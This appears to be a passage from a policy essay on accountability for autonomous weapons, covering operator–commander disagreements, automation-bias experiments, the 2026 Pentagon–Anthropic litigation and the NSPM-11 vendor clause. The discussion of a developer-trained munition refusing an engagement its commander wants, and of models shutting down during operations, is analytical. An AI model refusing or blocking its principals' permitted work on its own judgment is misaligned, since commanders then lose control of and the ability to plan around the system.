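The operator watches the weapon and may be the first to notice that it is slow to obey commands or is flying lower than it did in training. The directive requires a display that gives feedback on the system's status, and the services must certify that operators have completed training. But the display may not show why the weapon is doing something, and the operator may know little about the rest of the battle.

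The commander knows the mission's purpose. She may also know about a friendly patrol, or have intelligence that never reached the crew. But she may be responsible for hundreds of people and not be watching the munition. The department still expects her to understand the weapon, since the services must train operators and commanders in the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of its autonomy.

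A runtime monitor reacts faster than either of them, but it only applies rules that people wrote. It also makes enough errors that an alarm is only evidence that behavior is unintended. The monitor has no authority of its own. In NSPM-11, the White House defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control, a definition that excludes software.

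### Afterwards

Investigators can study the flight log, the radio traffic and the wreckage, and engineers can rerun the software on the recorded images. They may learn within a day that the truck carried a weather radar, which nobody knew during the attack. But they cannot easily recover an intention that nobody wrote down. After a bad result, a commander who authorized strikes on "any air-defense radar" may sincerely remember that she never meant to include those near a village.

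Investigators should use hindsight to decide whether an engagement was unintended, but not to assign blame. If a munition destroys a weather radar, the engagement was unintended, however convincing the tactical picture looked. Whether the crew was at fault depends on what a reasonable commander could have known at the time. Investigators who don't separate these findings give crews a reason not to report mistakes, because "unintended" may come to sound like "negligent".

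The directive provides for data collection, new tests and software corrections after fielding, but it makes no one responsible for deciding whether a strike was an unintended engagement, or for reporting one. Other rules partly fill this gap, since the department requires reports of possible law of war violations and the services investigate serious accidents. But those rules might not cover a munition wasted on a decoy in an empty field.

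Investigators can also disagree about what mattered most, as American and British officials did after the Tornado shoot-down of 2003.

### When the operator and the commander disagree

Suppose the munition drops to 30 meters, leaves its search pattern and follows a dry riverbed. The operator has never seen it do this, thinks its navigation has failed and wants to abort. The commander has read in an engineers' briefing that the software may use low ground to hide from radar, and a reconnaissance report places an enemy radar at the far end of the riverbed, so the commander wants to continue.

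None of the official texts settles who judges that behavior is unintended. The governable principle does not name anyone who decides whether to stop a system. The directive requires procedures for "trained operators" to deactivate functions, which gives operators the means to stop a weapon but no right to overrule a superior. The directive's requirement of human judgment applies to "commanders and operators" together.

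The chain of command therefore decides. American military law requires subordinates to obey lawful orders, so an operator whose commander tells him to let the munition continue must normally comply. He must still speak up, because the directive's duty of "appropriate care" applies to people who operate weapons as well as those who authorize or direct their use.

The higher-ranking person's judgment prevails, whether or not it is correct. Suppose that 1 flight in 100 has a navigation fault, and that 90 percent of faulty flights and 5 percent of healthy ones follow a path this strange. The operator, who knows only this, should estimate the chance of a fault at about 15 percent. The commander knows that about half of healthy flights over this terrain would follow the riverbed, so she should estimate it at about 2 percent. The operator has reasoned well, but the commander is right to be less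 worried.

But the operator may also have noticed that the munition is slow to respond to commands. If this happens on half of faulty flights but only 1 percent of healthy ones, the chance of a fault rises to about 48 percent, assuming the route and the delay are independent. The commander's explanation covers the route but not the delay, so if she overrules the operator before hearing about the delay, she will underestimate the chance of a fault.

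Who should have more influence depends on what the dispute is about:

| Subject of the dispute | Who is likely to know more | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the munition is obeying commands | The operator | The display must give feedback on system status |
| Whether the route serves the mission | The commander | Engagements must match the intentions of both |
| Whether testers examined this kind of flying | Engineers and testers, who are usually absent | Commanders must use the weapon consistently with its testing |
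| Whether a truck is an ambulance | Whoever has the better view | Nobody may order an attack on a vehicle known to be an ambulance |

With thirty seconds left, the commander and operator may not have time to compare what they know. The commander can prepare for this by authorizing the operator to pause an attack on his own judgment while reserving the decision to resume for herself. This works well for a munition that can circle for another ten minutes, but badly for a ship's gun when missiles are seconds away, because a pause may mean losing the ship. For the gun, the commander should define in advance the few conditions under which the operator may stop it.

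The directive's glossary has a term for only one of the two possible mistakes. If the commander wrongly overrules the operator and the munition destroys a weather radar, that is an unintended engagement. The other mistake is for the operator to wrongly abort a clever attack, which may lead to deaths when the enemy radar later guides a missile. A record of unintended engagements alone would therefore make cautious operators look better than they are.

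### Whether people notice and override errors

Operators' judgment is a useful safeguard only if they notice when a machine is wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily *automation bias*. The opposite tendency, to reject useful advice because it comes from software, is *algorithm aversion*.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn tested whether people rely on AI too little or too much, in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after seeing a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little more knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this bias leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Participants' reliance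 on the suggestions also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers had described the adviser as highly competent.

The curve suggests that a short course on AI could make some operators worse judges by giving them confidence without much understanding. The evidence is only indirect for soldiers, since the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a larger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments, 558 people judged from brief simulated drone images whether a target was an enemy or a civilian, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their judgment in more than half of cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level of chance, although the researchers had warned them that the robot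 could be wrong. The participants were again not soldiers, and the images were hard to read, so some deference was reasonable. A crew with a clear picture and time to study it would probably defer less.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, tested whether people notice a problem when the machine gives no warning. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, even though their other instruments showed everything they needed. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

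Experience with real weapons suggests that training and habits matter too. Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), and judged that the Navy's approach kept people more in control. A month later the Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, shot down an American jet, and investigators found that its crew had relied too much on the ship's technology. One accident does not refute the comparison, but a good tradition isn't enough when a crew has had little practice and does not know its equipment is faulty.

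These findings are good evidence that an operator's failure to object is a poor indication that the weapon is behaving as intended. They do not establish an error rate for trained crews, which would depend on the weapon, the display and the time available.

### The developer

The company that wrote a weapon's software may know better than any crew how it goes wrong. But the company usually cannot see what the weapon is doing, and it has no authority to decide the purpose of an operation.

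A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, was partly about how much a developer's judgment should count. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued in two courts.

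*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the positions of Anthropic and the department. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department makes military decisions. He said the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that Claude could not yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

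The courts reached different results under different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the company had no access to Claude once the department deployed it and that the limits on military use were purely contractual, so Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The department could therefore reasonably worry that a defense system using Claude might "fail to engage". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly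 constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the deployed model (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The appeals court relied instead on the company's role in training the model and on possible updates. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

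Claude is a general-purpose language model, but the same problem could arise in a weapon. Suppose a developer trains a munition's model to refuse certain attacks, and the munition refuses to engage a radar that the commander wants destroyed. The refusal is intended by the developer's standard but not by the commander's. It probably also counts as a failure under the directive, because the system did not perform as its users intended.

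The Pentagon's argument is strongest when commanders don't know that the software might refuse, because they can't plan around it. Anthropic's argument is strongest when the software is more likely to hit the wrong target than its users realize. Testing and full disclosure before deployment would help with both problems, but they would not settle who decides when the two sides still disagree about whether the software is good enough.

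#### The clause on vendors

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed in June while both lawsuits were pending, gives the decision to the government. The White House directs national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, "disable or degrade" it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

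The clause is ambiguous. As punctuated, the words about approval seem to apply only to modifying a system, so a company could not hold a remote off switch even with the government's consent. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) applies "without prior approval" to disabling and degrading as well. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), quotes the clause without the words about approval, which makes it sound like a ban on all material changes by vendors.

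Suppose a manufacturer discovers that a coding error makes every munition of one type mistake a certain weather radar for a military one. Under the fact sheet's reading, the manufacturer could have a remote cut-off if the government had agreed to one beforehand, but under the stricter reading it could only warn the department and wait. Either way, it would need approval for any material correction, which could delay the quick reprogramming that the directive calls for.

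There are good reasons for the clause. A company that can switch off a weapon can do so by mistake, under pressure from a foreign government or because it objects to a war, and an enemy who breaks into the company's network may gain the same power. But the clause also prevents the people who best understand a fault from acting on it themselves. It does not stop them from reporting the fault or affect an off switch that the crew controls.

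Some companies may still hesitate to raise problems. The memorandum tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. A warning about a fault is not such conduct on any fair reading, but a company that also asks for limits on use might worry that its requests would count. Developers have no seat on the directive's working group, whose members must be federal employees or active-duty service members. The officials who decide learn what developers know mainly through tests, documents and any warnings developers choose to give.

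### When AI initiates the action

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The doctrine is unclassified but unreleased. Bloomberg News reviewed the text and, in an account that NDTV republished, reported that it has a new chapter on the future of targeting. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates actions, and a future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

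Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This statement is compatible with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future. The doctrine does not replace Directive 3000.09, which already allows attacks without approval for each shot. It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output "without human oversight" and makes commanders responsible for "priorities, effects, and timing" whatever automated tools they use.

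The change from initiating attacks to monitoring an AI system matters for any test based on what operators intended. An operator who initiates an attack has a target in mind, whereas one who monitors an AI system may first learn of the target when the attack is under way. If he watches for eight seconds and does nothing, he may have agreed with the choice, trusted the software or not understood the situation.

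Experiments on automation bias give a strong reason not to treat an operator's silence as intention, since people often miss errors that their instruments plainly show. If silence counted as intention, a strike on a weather radar would be intended because the operator had a chance to stop it and did not. Fewer engagements would then be recorded as unintended as operators became less attentive.

It makes more sense to judge the weapon's behavior against the target description that the commander authorized before launch. The operator then checks whether each attack fits that description. An objection he raises too late is still useful evidence that something went wrong, even if his intention does not decide whether the behavior was unintended.

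Checking can become impossible if one person monitors too many weapons. Suppose an operator watches 12 munitions, each of which begins an attack every six minutes, and needs ten seconds to check each attack. Checking all 120 attacks in an hour would take only 20 minutes, but attacks tend to come in clusters. If four munitions find targets at the same moment and each leaves the operator seven seconds to abort, he can't properly check even one.

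AI can also shape the commander's intention before launch. If software mislabels a weather radar as an enemy air-defense radar and she approves a list of 40 targets that includes it, the weather radar becomes an object she chose. An order to attack "items 1 to 40" then makes it much easier to argue that she intended the strike. An order to attack "enemy air-defense radars on this list" avoids this problem, because the weather radar doesn't fit the description.

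Gallego asked Hegseth in June how the department would reduce the risks if a revised directive limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. One useful measure would be to require commanders to record, before launch, their intended targets and the limits that apply. Investigators could then compare the flight log with that record instead of relying only on the memories of people who already know how the mission ended.
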